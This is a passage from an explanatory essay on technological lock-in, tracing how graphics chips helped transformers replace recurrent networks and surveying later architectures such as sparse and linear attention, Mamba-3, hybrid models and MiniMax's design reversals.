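In the other half of the time, people still had to review the changes, test them and put them into service. Another Google paper from the same year, *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, covers the company's move from x86 alone to both x86 and Arm, across nearly 40,000 code changes. Google had the source code for its programs and could recompile most of them, so it had little need for a translator like Rosetta. Much of the remaining work was in tests, build settings and the rollout.

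An Itanium launched today would therefore be easier to adopt, at least for customers who have their source code and good tests. But tests cover only what someone thought to check, and a bank that has relied on a program for forty years may not know everything the program does. Making code easier to write would help IPv6 even less. The major operating systems have supported it for years, but network operators still lack a reason to switch before others do.

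Some switching costs come from the machinery that computers control rather than the software. A reader of Corbet's article described an industrial plant whose managers heard, around the time Itanium was new, that their next control system would run on it. Installing that system would have meant replacing the giant machines that the old computers controlled, so the plant kept the old computers.

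## Graphics chips and the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer

The machines people already own can determine which ideas look good. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, calls this effect the hardware lottery. An idea wins when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. An idea that loses can look like a failure for decades.

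This lock-in constrains a lone designer more than the typewriter keyboard does, because she can use a layout that other typists don't, but she can't train a neural network on a chip that nobody has built.

### Chips made for games

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had nearly all the parts. They had invented backpropagation at least three times since 1963. This procedure calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and they had used it to train networks on images. But most of the field ignored deep networks, which have many layers of arithmetic, until the 2010s.

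Hooker blames the processors of the time. An ordinary processor, or CPU, is good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another, and it fetches its data through a narrow channel to memory. A neural network needs millions of simple multiplications, and a CPU works through them in sequence even though most don't depend on each other. In the 1980s and 1990s several groups built parallel machines, but designed most of them for the logic programs that dominated AI research. A few groups made chips for neural networks, but these didn't sell well enough to pay for a second version.

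The graphics processing unit (GPU) was developed for video games. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021) recount its history in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*. Two of them work for the chipmaker Nvidia, and the third was its chief scientist. To draw a three-dimensional scene, a computer has to calculate where the corners of many triangles in the game's world appear on the screen, which means multiplying each corner's coordinates by a four-by-four table of numbers, or matrix. Nvidia's GeForce 256 of 1999 did this in fixed circuits. Game makers wanted more elaborate effects, so in 2001 and 2002 Nvidia made parts of its GPUs programmable.

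By then scientists had noticed how much arithmetic graphics chips could do. A GeForce 6 could do 108 billion operations a second, compared with 8 billion for a CPU of the same period. But to use the chips, scientists had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing triangles. In 2006 Nvidia launched CUDA, a programming language that removed this requirement, and the company supported university centres that taught people to use it.

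The history of graphics chips is more like the panda's thumb than the history of the typewriter is. An old part acquired a new use, and each version had to sell before the next could be made.

The new use for graphics chips became obvious in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained a network called AlexNet on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, as Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Almost none of the leading computer vision papers had used neural networks before then, but almost all of them did afterwards. Around the same time, Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that found cats in internet images. Other researchers soon did the same with GPUs, using four according to Hooker and 48 according to Dally and colleagues.

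Neural networks also needed more data. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, far larger than any before it, that Stanford researchers completed in 2009. A Swiss group had trained a similar network on GPUs in 2011 and won four contests with smaller collections, but Hsu notes that this didn't move the field. So a lack of data was partly responsible for Hooker's lost decades. Without video games, somebody would probably have built a cheap parallel chip eventually, though the failures of the 1990s suggest that it could have taken much longer.

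### One word at a time, or all at once

For language, the usual choice in the years after AlexNet was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running memory forward. Its rule is

memory after this word = f(memory after the previous word, this word)

where training sets the weights inside f. The best-known kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory) of 1997, which also learns what to keep in the memory and what to drop.

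Given the sentence "Ann taught herself", a recurrent network computes a memory from "Ann", a second from that memory and "taught", and a third from the second memory and "herself". It can't start on the third until it has finished the second. A text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 such steps in sequence, and adding more arithmetic units to the chip doesn't reduce that number.

Engineers can fill some of the idle units by having the chip process many texts at once, but its memory limits how many. According to *M²RNN* (2026), a large model rarely leaves enough memory for the 16 or more texts per GPU needed to use the chip's matrix circuits properly. If a block has room for 16 texts and gets four, three quarters of its arithmetic is wasted on padding.

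*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which replaces the recurrent network's sequence of steps with an operation called attention that compares every word with every other. Attention first multiplies each word's list of numbers by three tables of trained weights, producing three new lists called the query, the key and the value. The query represents what information would help to interpret the word, the key represents what information the word can provide, and the value is the information it passes on.

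Suppose training has produced these queries and keys (the numbers are invented, and real lists are much longer):

| Word | Query | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| taught | 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| herself | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, −1 |

For "herself", attention then works like this:

1. Multiply its query by each key, entry by entry, and add up the results. "Ann" scores 4, "taught" 0 and "herself" 2.
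2. Divide by the square root of the length of the lists, here 2, which keeps the scores from growing too large in long lists. That leaves 2, 0 and 1.
3. Turn the scores into shares. Raising e (about 2.718) to each score gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives 67%, 9% and 24%.
4. Mix the values in those proportions. The new description of "herself" is 0.67 times Ann's value, plus 0.09 times that of "taught", plus 0.24 times its own.

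So the network now describes "herself" mostly in terms of Ann, which is what a reader does too. The other two words go through the same steps:

| | Share from "Ann" | Share from "taught" | Share from "herself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| taught | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| herself | 67% | 9% | 24% |

Vaswani and colleagues write the whole operation in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

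Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values stacked into three matrices, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts the scores into shares, as in step 3. The product QKᵀ contains all nine scores. None of them depends on another, so a GPU can compute them together. A text of 1,000 words has a million scores, but one matrix multiplication still produces them all.

A transformer must still do some steps in order. It has several layers (six in the encoder and six in the decoder of the original), and each needs the output of the one before. It also generates text one word at a time, since each new word depends on the ones before it, and designers prevent the processing of each word from using later words. The big saving in time comes during training, when the whole text is known in advance.

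Attention takes less arithmetic than recurrence on short texts and more on long ones. For a text of n words, with d numbers describing each, one layer of attention takes roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². With d at 512, as in the smaller original transformer, a 50-word sentence needs about 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with recurrence. The two are equal at 512 words, and at 5,000 words attention needs about ten times as many. On long texts, attention trains faster only if the chip can do enough of those operations at once.

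### Five years to leave

In 2017 recurrent networks were the established way to handle language. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the larger of two transformers scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier score, about 26.4, came from several networks combined. The smaller transformer reached 27.3 after 12 hours of training on eight GPUs. A single network of Google's existing recurrent system scored 24.6 and took an estimated seven times more computation to train than the smaller transformer.

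*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) lists the kinds of network that ran on Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

| Date | Kind of work | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Using trained models | 29% | None |
| April 2019 | Training and using | 21% | 21% |
| February 2020 | Using trained models | 29% | 28% |
| October 2022 | Training | 2% | 57% |

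The rows aren't quite comparable, because the last covers only training. Products built on recurrent networks were still heavily used in 2020, and some may have kept running after people stopped training new ones. But more than 90% of Google's training ran on TPUs, so by October 2022 hardly anyone there was training a recurrent network. That switch took about five years, whereas the move to IPv6, which internet engineers published in 1998, is still only about half done.

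Several things made it easy to switch from recurrent networks to the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues published their code, so other teams could try the transformer without rebuilding it from a description. They also tested it on public data for which rivals had already reported scores, so nobody had to guess which design was better, as the buyers of early reactors had to. The transformer also ran on GPUs that people already had.

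The old weights were useless in the new architecture, but that mattered less than it sounds because research teams often retrain their models anyway, and they could reuse the same training text. Users had nothing to relearn, since a translation program still takes in a sentence and gives one back. Most importantly, a team that switched alone got the whole benefit immediately, unlike a network operator who adopts IPv6.

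Some researchers lost the use of hard-won skill in tuning recurrent networks when the field switched to the transformer. Retraining models has since become far more expensive, so leaving the transformer today would cost more than that switch did. Hooker cites an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the leading models have grown a great deal since then.

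The transformer was partly a leap. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, and it helped, so that step was an ordinary incremental improvement. The Google team then removed the recurrence and changed several other things to compensate. For instance, attention by itself ignores word order, so they added numbers that mark each word's position. Much of the rest, including the split between a part that processes the input and a part that produces the output, came from earlier networks. The successful leaps in the MATLAB contests also reused a lot of old code.

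Two other teams had already replaced recurrence with convolution, in which each layer processes only nearby words, so that their models could train in parallel. This makes it less likely that the move away from recurrence depended on one lucky team. The transformer's designers also arrived at their design partly by experiment. According to the contribution note in their paper, one of them tested "countless model variants".

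### How much better it was

One way to measure such a change is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computation the old method needs to match the new one. If an LSTM needs 800 units of computation to predict text as well as a transformer does with 100, the gain is 8.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers by training both in many sizes on the same collection of web text. The gain depended on scale. It was a factor of 7.9 at the weaker of two performance levels, 29 at the stronger, and about 77 when they extended the trend to the amounts of computation used in 2017.

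It grows because the two designs improve at different rates. Some error is unavoidable, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The avoidable part shrinks according to

avoidable error = A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants fitted to each design. For the transformer α was 0.093 and for the LSTM 0.067. That looks like a small difference, but it means that each tenfold increase in computation removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable error and only 14% of the LSTM's. With these slopes, every time the LSTM gets ten times more computation, the gain nearly doubles.

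The improvements after 2017 were much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to the arithmetic between layers, the marking of word positions, the training schedule and so on. Most gave less than a factor of 2, and together they gave less than a factor of 10. The gains also didn't grow with scale. A transformer with its main parts reverted to an early style had nearly the same slope as a modern one. At small scale, all the changes together, including the move away from the LSTM, gave a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate measurements, because the gains overlapped.

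They used these results and some estimates by other researchers to reconstruct the progress up to 2023. The gains multiply, so a fair way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms, which add.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
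| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The second row is a change in how to divide extra computation between network size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised putting most of it into a bigger network, and in 2022 a team at DeepMind found that the network and its training text should grow at the same rate. Together the first two rows make up 88% of the progress on this scale.

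The total is very sensitive to the assumptions behind it. The largest transformer they trained had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM about 20 million, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend across roughly five powers of ten. When they varied the gap between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction, while holding fixed the error measured at one point in the tested range, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two big changes still received more than half the credit in every variation. They also admit that little has been published on scaling up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

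Still, one change of architecture seems to outweigh a large collection of tweaks here, whereas in the programming contests leaps supplied about two fifths of the progress and tweaks the rest. The next such change may be hard to find, because researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some designs might do worse than the incumbent when small and better when large. On the fitness landscape, a design's height depends on how much computation it gets, so someone who can run only small tests may miss a design that would be the higher peak at large scale.

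### Merit or fit?

The 2017 translation scores don't show how much of the transformer's advantage came from its merit and how much from its fit to GPUs. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the computation used in training by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and their speed, so any time a recurrent network left a GPU idle counted as computation.

Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, so idle time did not affect the result. By that measure the transformer was still 8 to 29 times more efficient in the tests. A likely reason, unrelated to the chips' origin in video games, is memory. A recurrent network has to fit everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, so if "Ann" came 500 words ago, it has to retain the name through 500 updates. A transformer keeps the keys and values of all the earlier words in its window and can use any of them directly.

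But the transformer's designers clearly cared how well it fit the hardware. They could choose between two common ways of scoring a query against a key, one using a small neural network and the other using simple multiplication. The two need a similar amount of arithmetic in theory, but the designers chose multiplication because highly tuned matrix code already existed for it, which made it much faster in practice. Their own tests hinted that a more sophisticated scoring method might give better results.

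The best test of the question would be to let recurrent networks train in parallel as well. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, a project at Apple, came close to doing that. Their method treats the memory after each word as an unknown and solves for all of them together:

1. Guess the memory after every word.
2. Replace the network's rule, near each guess, with a linear approximation.
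3. Correct all the guesses at once, and repeat from step 2 until they settle.

The third step can run in parallel because two linear updates in a row are equivalent to one. The chip can merge updates 1 and 2 while it merges updates 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 words. Three corrections were enough for the networks tested, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than going word by word.

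With most of the waiting gone, researchers trained an LSTM-style model with nearly 7 billion weights. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The LSTM-style model's perplexity was 9.16, and a similarly sized transformer's was 9.55. The two models scored about the same on tests of knowledge and common sense. Mamba2, a newer alternative, did better than both.

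This is hard to reconcile with the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found, which at this scale would leave an LSTM hundreds of times behind. The two experiments used different text and settings, but the results probably differ mainly because the experiments tested different designs. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain, single-layer, 2017-style LSTM. The other experiment took a modern transformer, replaced the attention with a recurrent part, and borrowed some components from Mamba. It also simplified the recurrence so that each number in the memory updates separately from the others. If that explanation is right, much of the transformer's advantage comes from the structure around the attention, which a recurrent network can use too. The figure of 352 would then measure the effect of the whole 2017 transformer design.

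Recurrence also has advantages. Danieli and colleagues tested single-layer networks on whether a string of zeros and ones had an odd number of ones. This is easy with a running memory, which only has to flip each time a one appears. Their recurrent networks were right every time, while the transformer was right 53% of the time, about the same as guessing.

There may be no design that fully combines the transformer's parallelism with the range of problems a traditional recurrent network can solve. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, show that traditional recurrent networks can solve problems that transformers cannot, and that these problems are hard to split into parts that run side by side. One such problem is determining whether a chain of links connects two points in a large network. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists do, that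 certain classes of problems are distinct. In their experiments, only the traditional recurrent networks learned the connection task well.

They also estimate how many more sequential steps the extra power requires. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), the shortest possible chain of dependent steps is 16 to 20 times longer for a traditional recurrent network than for a transformer, however many processors there are. Apple's method doesn't refute this, because it is certain to reach the right answer only after as many corrections as there are tokens, though three happened to be enough for those simplified networks.

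The transformer's apparent fit to Nvidia's chips is partly a fit to any machine that gets its speed by doing many calculations at once. Single processors stopped getting much faster in the mid-2000s, and nearly all the growth in computing power since then has come from using more of them together. Demand for games influenced when researchers got a cheap parallel chip and who sold it to them, but it probably wasn't the reason parallel designs won.

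On balance, the transformer seems to have won both because it was a better design and because it suited graphics chips, and these two causes can be only partly separated. Comparing designs by the number of operations they use corrects for the time chips spend idle, but not for the years researchers spent on the design that trained faster. There is no record of a better design that people knew about in 2017 and passed over, so there is no case here for third-degree path dependence.

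### Chips built for the winner

After 2012, neural networks also began to influence chips, as chipmakers started designing for them. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits that multiply two four-by-four matrices and add the result to a third in one instruction, which does the work of 128 separate operations. Dally and colleagues estimate that a single Nvidia GPU from 2020 could run a trained network 317 times as fast as one from 2012, mostly because of changes like this.

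These circuits suit matrix multiplication in general, so switching from recurrent networks to the transformer didn't require new chips, and most of the transformer's current rivals can run on the same ones. Designs that need other operations are at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. It may have been a poor idea anyway, but few people had the resources to find out.

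Some chips go further and build the transformer itself into their circuits. In 2024 the American start-up Etched announced one called Sohu, which trades the ability to run most other kinds of network for speed. By Hooker's figures, developing a new chip in 2019 took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, and made commercial sense only if the chip was then used for more than three years. The transformer would therefore have to stay in wide use for about six years from the start of development. If there were a 10% chance each year that the field switched to another architecture, the chance of the transformer lasting six years would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. After a switch, the owner of a transformer-only chip could lose nearly everything spent on it, whereas the owner of an ordinary GPU would lose little.

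A chip can keep some flexibility without giving up much area or power. Google's TPU v4 has small processors for the large lookup tables in recommendation systems, which ordinary matrix circuits handle poorly. These processors take up 5% of the chip's area and power, and Jouppi and colleagues report that they make recommendation models five to seven times faster. But Google already knew that it needed recommendation systems, and it is much harder to justify setting aside 5% of a chip for an architecture that nobody has invented.

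Two Google DeepMind engineers, writing for the blog Computer Architecture Today, fear that AI could get stuck in a local optimum. Chips favour certain algorithms, those algorithms come to dominate, and companies then build even more specialised chips for them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests text diffusion as one approach the field might neglect. In text diffusion, a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word.

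The engineers also acknowledge that matrix multiplication may dominate because it has kept delivering better results as people added more computation. If so, concentrating on one kind of chip speeds up progress for everyone. Cowan's reactor planner faced the same choice, and she also couldn't tell whether the leading technology was better without paying to develop the alternative.

The most often mentioned alternative is neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, hardware. The brain has about 85 billion neurons and, as Hooker notes, runs on roughly the power of an electric shaver. Neuromorphic chips try to achieve some of that efficiency by keeping memory and processing together and by having artificial neurons send signals only when something happens. IBM and Intel have both built research versions. The transformer's large, dense multiplications leave these neurons few idle periods in which to save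 power, so the chips need different algorithms, and researchers have little reason to develop those while hardly anyone owns the chips. Computer Architecture Today describes such alternatives as still far from the mainstream, with money, skilled people and software concentrated on the incumbent technology.

In 2026, supporters of alternatives to the transformer were still blaming GPU economics for its dominance. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that cheap matrix multiplication made the transformer "the path of least resistance" and that AI designers should copy the cortex, whose regions have different structures for different functions. The cortex's anatomy is a good reason to try such designs, but it isn't evidence enough that they would be better. Evolution was also constrained by the biology already in place, so the brain may be stuck at a local optimum too.

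## The transformer and its challengers since 2017

Every leading language model with a published design still descends, at least in part, from the 2017 transformer. Lock-in could explain this, if developers stay with the transformer because switching would cost too much. Merit could also explain it, if the transformer keeps beating the rivals they try. There may also be little better to find, so that any good design performs about the same.

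These explanations predict different things. If the transformer dominates because of lock-in, developers should know of a rival that does clearly better with the same computation, but not use it. If it dominates on merit, rivals should fall behind when developers test them at full size, and companies that abandon the transformer should return to it. If no design would do much better, very different designs should reach nearly the same scores.

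The known proofs are too narrow to settle the matter by showing that no design can do much better than the transformer. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues about full attention, which compares every token with every other. If a standard conjecture about hard problems is true, the computation required must grow with the square of the text's length. Designs that don't compute full attention aren't subject to this limit, and several already exist.

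### Nine years of replaced parts

*LLM Architecture Gallery*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, catalogues the designs of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Here are four from late 2026 beside the original transformer.

| Model | Released | Weights | Used per token | Layers | How the layers use earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (larger version) | June 2017 | 0.2 billion | All | 6 + 6 | Full attention in every layer |
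| MiniMax M3's successor | October 2026 | 428 billion | 5.4% | 60 | Sparse attention in all |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 5.2% | 72 | Sparse attention in all |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 3.7% | 93 | Linear attention in 69, sparse in 24 |
| Marin's base model | November 2026 | 535 billion | 4.3% | 48 | Nearby text only in 36, full attention in 12 |

Sparse attention uses only a limited selection of earlier tokens, up to 2,048 in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Linear attention compresses all the earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

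The small percentages in the fourth column come from a change to the feed-forward part of each layer. In 2017 a layer had attention, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Most large models now replace the one big feed-forward network with a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few of many small networks for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro picks 16 out of 896, plus two that always run, so it needs far less computation than its size suggests.

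Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes a test by MiniMax, a Chinese developer, of how finely to divide the experts. MiniMax trained two models on 500 billion tokens each, both with 17.8 billion weights and 2 billion active per token. One used 2 of 32 large experts for each token, and the other used 8 of 128 small ones. The small experts raised the score on a mathematics test from 19.6 to 24.1 and on a programming test from 29.7 to 32.5, but made much less difference to general knowledge. This tweak is typical in that a developer can try it without changing anything else.

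Designers have also changed how a model keeps track of word order. The 2017 transformer added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position. Most later models use rotary encoding, which rotates the query and the key by an angle that grows with position. If each position adds 10 degrees, words 4 and 7 are rotated by 40 and 70 degrees. The score between them depends on the 30-degree difference, so the same two words would get the same score at positions 104 and 107. Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's July 2026 model, uses no position encoding. Most of its layers process the text in order, so they can track position without it. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, thinks K3 is the first model at this level to omit position encoding.

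Many of the changes to attention save memory. As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. A model with 295 billion weights that Tencent released in April 2026 uses ordinary attention in all 80 layers. By Raschka's figures, it needs about 86 gigabytes to store the keys and values for a text of 262,144 tokens, while Kimi K3, which is more than nine times larger, needs about 7 gigabytes for a text of the same length.

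Other parts have changed less visibly. Normalisation rescales the numbers inside the network so that they don't swell or shrink across dozens of layers, and many current models use a simpler version than the 2017 one. The optimiser is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. The original team used Adam, which sets the step size for each weight separately. Moonshot used a version of Muon, a newer optimiser that works out the update for a whole table of weights together. K3's layers can also draw selectively on the output of much earlier layers. Raschka reports that this adds about 4% to the cost of training and improves results slightly.

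Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) estimates that all this, together with better data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 8 to 29, even in the small tests by Gundlach and colleagues. So a year of replacing parts brought a good deal less than that one switch, but it didn't require a new paradigm.

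Tokenisation has hardly changed. The 2017 transformer split text by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often, so that "t" and "h" become "th" and later "the". The vocabulary has grown from about 37,000 tokens to 163,840 in Kimi K3.1 Pro, but models still use a fixed list. *At the base, the architecture wars are over* (2026), an essay from the consultancy Brightbeam, points out that a fixed list suits common English but splits gene names and medical abbreviations badly. Meta published a design in December 2024 that reads raw bytes and learns where to divide them, but none of the models in the table uses it.

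In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka asks whether developers are "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". That was a fair description of the models of 2024, but it is less fair to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has no position encoding and no layer with full attention. Developers reached that design through a series of models that each worked and found users, like the chains of working metabolisms in Wagner's model. Many small changes can therefore add up to a very different architecture.

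### Memories of a fixed size

Linear attention is ordinary attention without the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights that sum to one. The network can then keep a running total, which it updates after each word, instead of storing every earlier key and value separately.

Suppose keys have two entries and values are single numbers. The memory has two slots, and both start at 0.

1. The first word has key (1, 0) and value 5. Multiplying the key by the value and adding the result makes the memory (5, 0).
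2. The second word has key (0, 1) and value 7, so the memory becomes (5, 7).
3. A later word with the query (1, 0) multiplies each slot by its own entry and adds up the results. It gets 5, the first word's value.

Simple addition fails when another word has the same key, (1, 0), but a different value, such as 9. The memory becomes (14, 7), and the same query now returns 14, which is neither value. A variant called DeltaNet first looks up the value stored under that key, 5, and adds only the difference, 4. The memory becomes (9, 7), and the query returns the newer value. SemiAnalysis (2026) traces the later steps. Gated DeltaNet also shrinks the whole memory a little at each word, so that old entries fade. Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot uses in K3, lets each slot fade at its own rate.

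All these updates are linear, so a chip can combine them in parallel during training, as it can with Apple's simplified recurrent networks. When the model generates text, its memory stays the same size however long the text gets. But a memory with two slots can keep only two unrelated items apart, and the memories in real models, though much bigger, also fill up.

State-space models reach nearly the same place from control theory, which describes how a system's internal state responds to inputs over time. The best-known family is Mamba. In Mamba-2 the rule is

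memory after this word = α × (memory after the previous word) + γ × B × (this word)

output = C × memory

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old memory to keep. The network works out α, γ, B and C afresh for every word. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, note that C plays the part of the query, B the key, and the word itself the value.

Mamba-3 changes three things. Each update to the model's memory uses the previous word's input as well as the current word's. The model also does up to four times more arithmetic each time it fetches data from the chip's memory, at about the same speed, because the chip would otherwise sit idle while waiting for data. And the model's memory can rotate as well as fade. Rotation helps with problems like the one the transformer failed in Apple's tests, deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. If an arrow starts out pointing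 up and each 1 turns it half a circle, it points up after an even number of 1s and down after an odd number. A memory that can only fade cannot flip like this. On arithmetic tasks of this sort, Mamba-2 did no better than guessing, while Mamba-3 solved them almost perfectly.

At 1.5 billion weights, the best version of Mamba-3 scored an average of 2.2 percentage points higher than a transformer across language tests, and 1.8 points higher than Gated DeltaNet. This is evidence that the transformer is not the best possible architecture for small models. However, Kimi K3 is nearly two thousand times larger, and nobody has published a pure Mamba-3 model anywhere near that size.

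### Hybrids

Most developers who adopt layers with a fixed-size memory also keep a few attention layers. The memory summarizes the text efficiently, and the attention layers can look up an exact name or number from much earlier in it.

Moonshot first tried this in *Kimi Linear*, a 48-billion-weight model released in October 2025. Moonshot's paper compares the model with other designs, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. *Kimi Linear* scored highest on a test of general knowledge (51.0) and on a test of finding things in a 128,000-token text (84.3). Its designers described it as a drop-in replacement for full attention. Nine months later, Moonshot announced a model nearly sixty times as large with the same design.

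*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that hybrid models now most commonly use global attention in about one layer in four. Kimi K3 uses it in 24 of 93 layers, and a model from the South Korean company Upstage uses it in 12 of 48. Exceptions include Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has one attention layer for every four Mamba-2 layers, and the largest Ling model, which has one for every seven linear layers.

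These companies' agreement on one in four is weaker evidence of a real peak than it looks, because they read each other's papers and can copy a ratio as easily as the MATLAB contestants copied code. Separate searches that kept ending there would be stronger evidence.

Hybrids also remove much of the risk of switching, so linear attention could get into a 2.8-trillion-weight model without having to beat the transformer outright. A developer can replace some of the layers, check the results, and replace more in the next model, much as Apple's customers could move to a new chip while still running their old programs.

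### A company that left full attention, came back and left again

MiniMax provides the best evidence of what happens when a developer tries to move away from full attention. Its early 2025 models mixed linear and full attention. In October 2025 it released M2 with full attention in all 62 layers, and people asked why the company had gone backwards. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun gives the training team's answer.

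The hybrid had looked just as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time and in small trial models. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team devised a quicker test for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But they couldn't tell whether the quicker test would still be reliable for an even larger model, or whether other weaknesses would appear at that scale.

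MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, in which most layers use only nearby text. In results Raschka gives from the M2 technical report, the full-attention and sliding-window versions both scored 99 on two tests of finding things in texts of 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 on a test of picking out common words, and the sliding window scored 72. In an earlier attempt, the team had converted a model partway through its training. Sun thinks this failed because the attention patterns that fetch earlier text form early in training, and later training can hardly change them.

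Many readers concluded that cheaper attention was finished. tscholak (2025), in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, a reply from a builder of hybrids, objected that MiniMax had said nothing of the kind, and the company's next move bore this out. In June 2026 it released M3, with sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, explain the method:

1. Divide the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens.
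2. Use a small, cheap calculation to score the current token against every earlier one, and give each block its highest score.
3. Keep 16 blocks, including the one that contains the current token. That makes at most 2,048 tokens.
4. Run ordinary attention on those and ignore the rest.

Three models of 109 billion weights were each trained on 3 trillion tokens. One used full attention throughout, another used sparse attention almost from the start, and the third switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens.

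| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Switched late |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| Finding facts in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

Most of these gaps are small; three points on the programming test is about five problems out of 164. Using sparse attention from the start seems to work at least as well as full attention, while switching to it late slightly lowered scores on mathematics and programming. On a text of a million tokens, the sparse design cuts the arithmetic for attention by a factor of 28.4, processes a prompt 14.2 times faster and generates text 7.6 times faster. The lightweight scoring in step 2 limits the saving because it still has to cover every earlier token.

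By October 2026 MiniMax was using sparse attention in every layer. The company doesn't seem trapped by its past, since it went back to full attention because the alternative was worse, and dropped it again within a year, when it had a better alternative. Still, Lai and colleagues explain that they chose sparse attention partly "to maximally reuse existing software and hardware infrastructure". The tools built around the transformer therefore influenced MiniMax's choice of replacement, though they didn't prevent the change.

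### Writing a passage all at once

Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks or noise and refine all of it, so they can fill in many tokens at a time instead of writing word by word.

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, can be compared unusually directly with the ordinary Gemma 4 because both use the same underlying network. The Brightbeam essay reports that DiffusionGemma writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip but scores lower than Gemma 4 on every headline test. Google recommends it for jobs where speed matters most, such as filling in code while a programmer types. Because the underlying network is still a transformer, transformers could remain dominant even if diffusion completely replaced other ways of generating text.

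Recurrence has returned in another form, in models that send each token through the same layers more than once. GLM-5.4, a Chinese model of about 750 billion weights from November 2026, has 78 layers and runs 28 of them twice. Looping adds depth without adding weights, but each extra pass still takes computation. Raschka reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that a small model called Nanbeige 4.2 ran its whole stack twice and kept about 75% of the token efficiency of a standard design. Further passes gave barely any gain.

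*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares a recurrent model with an ordinary transformer twice as deep, giving both the same amount of training computation. It measures how many bits each model needs to encode a byte of text, so lower is better. With the least training computation, the recurrent model needed 0.783 bits and the transformer 0.769. With the most, they needed 0.718 and 0.717. The recurrent model nearly caught up but did not go ahead, as one would expect if there were little better than the transformer to find. However, the two designs are closely related, which could also explain the similar results.

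### The cost of proving a rival

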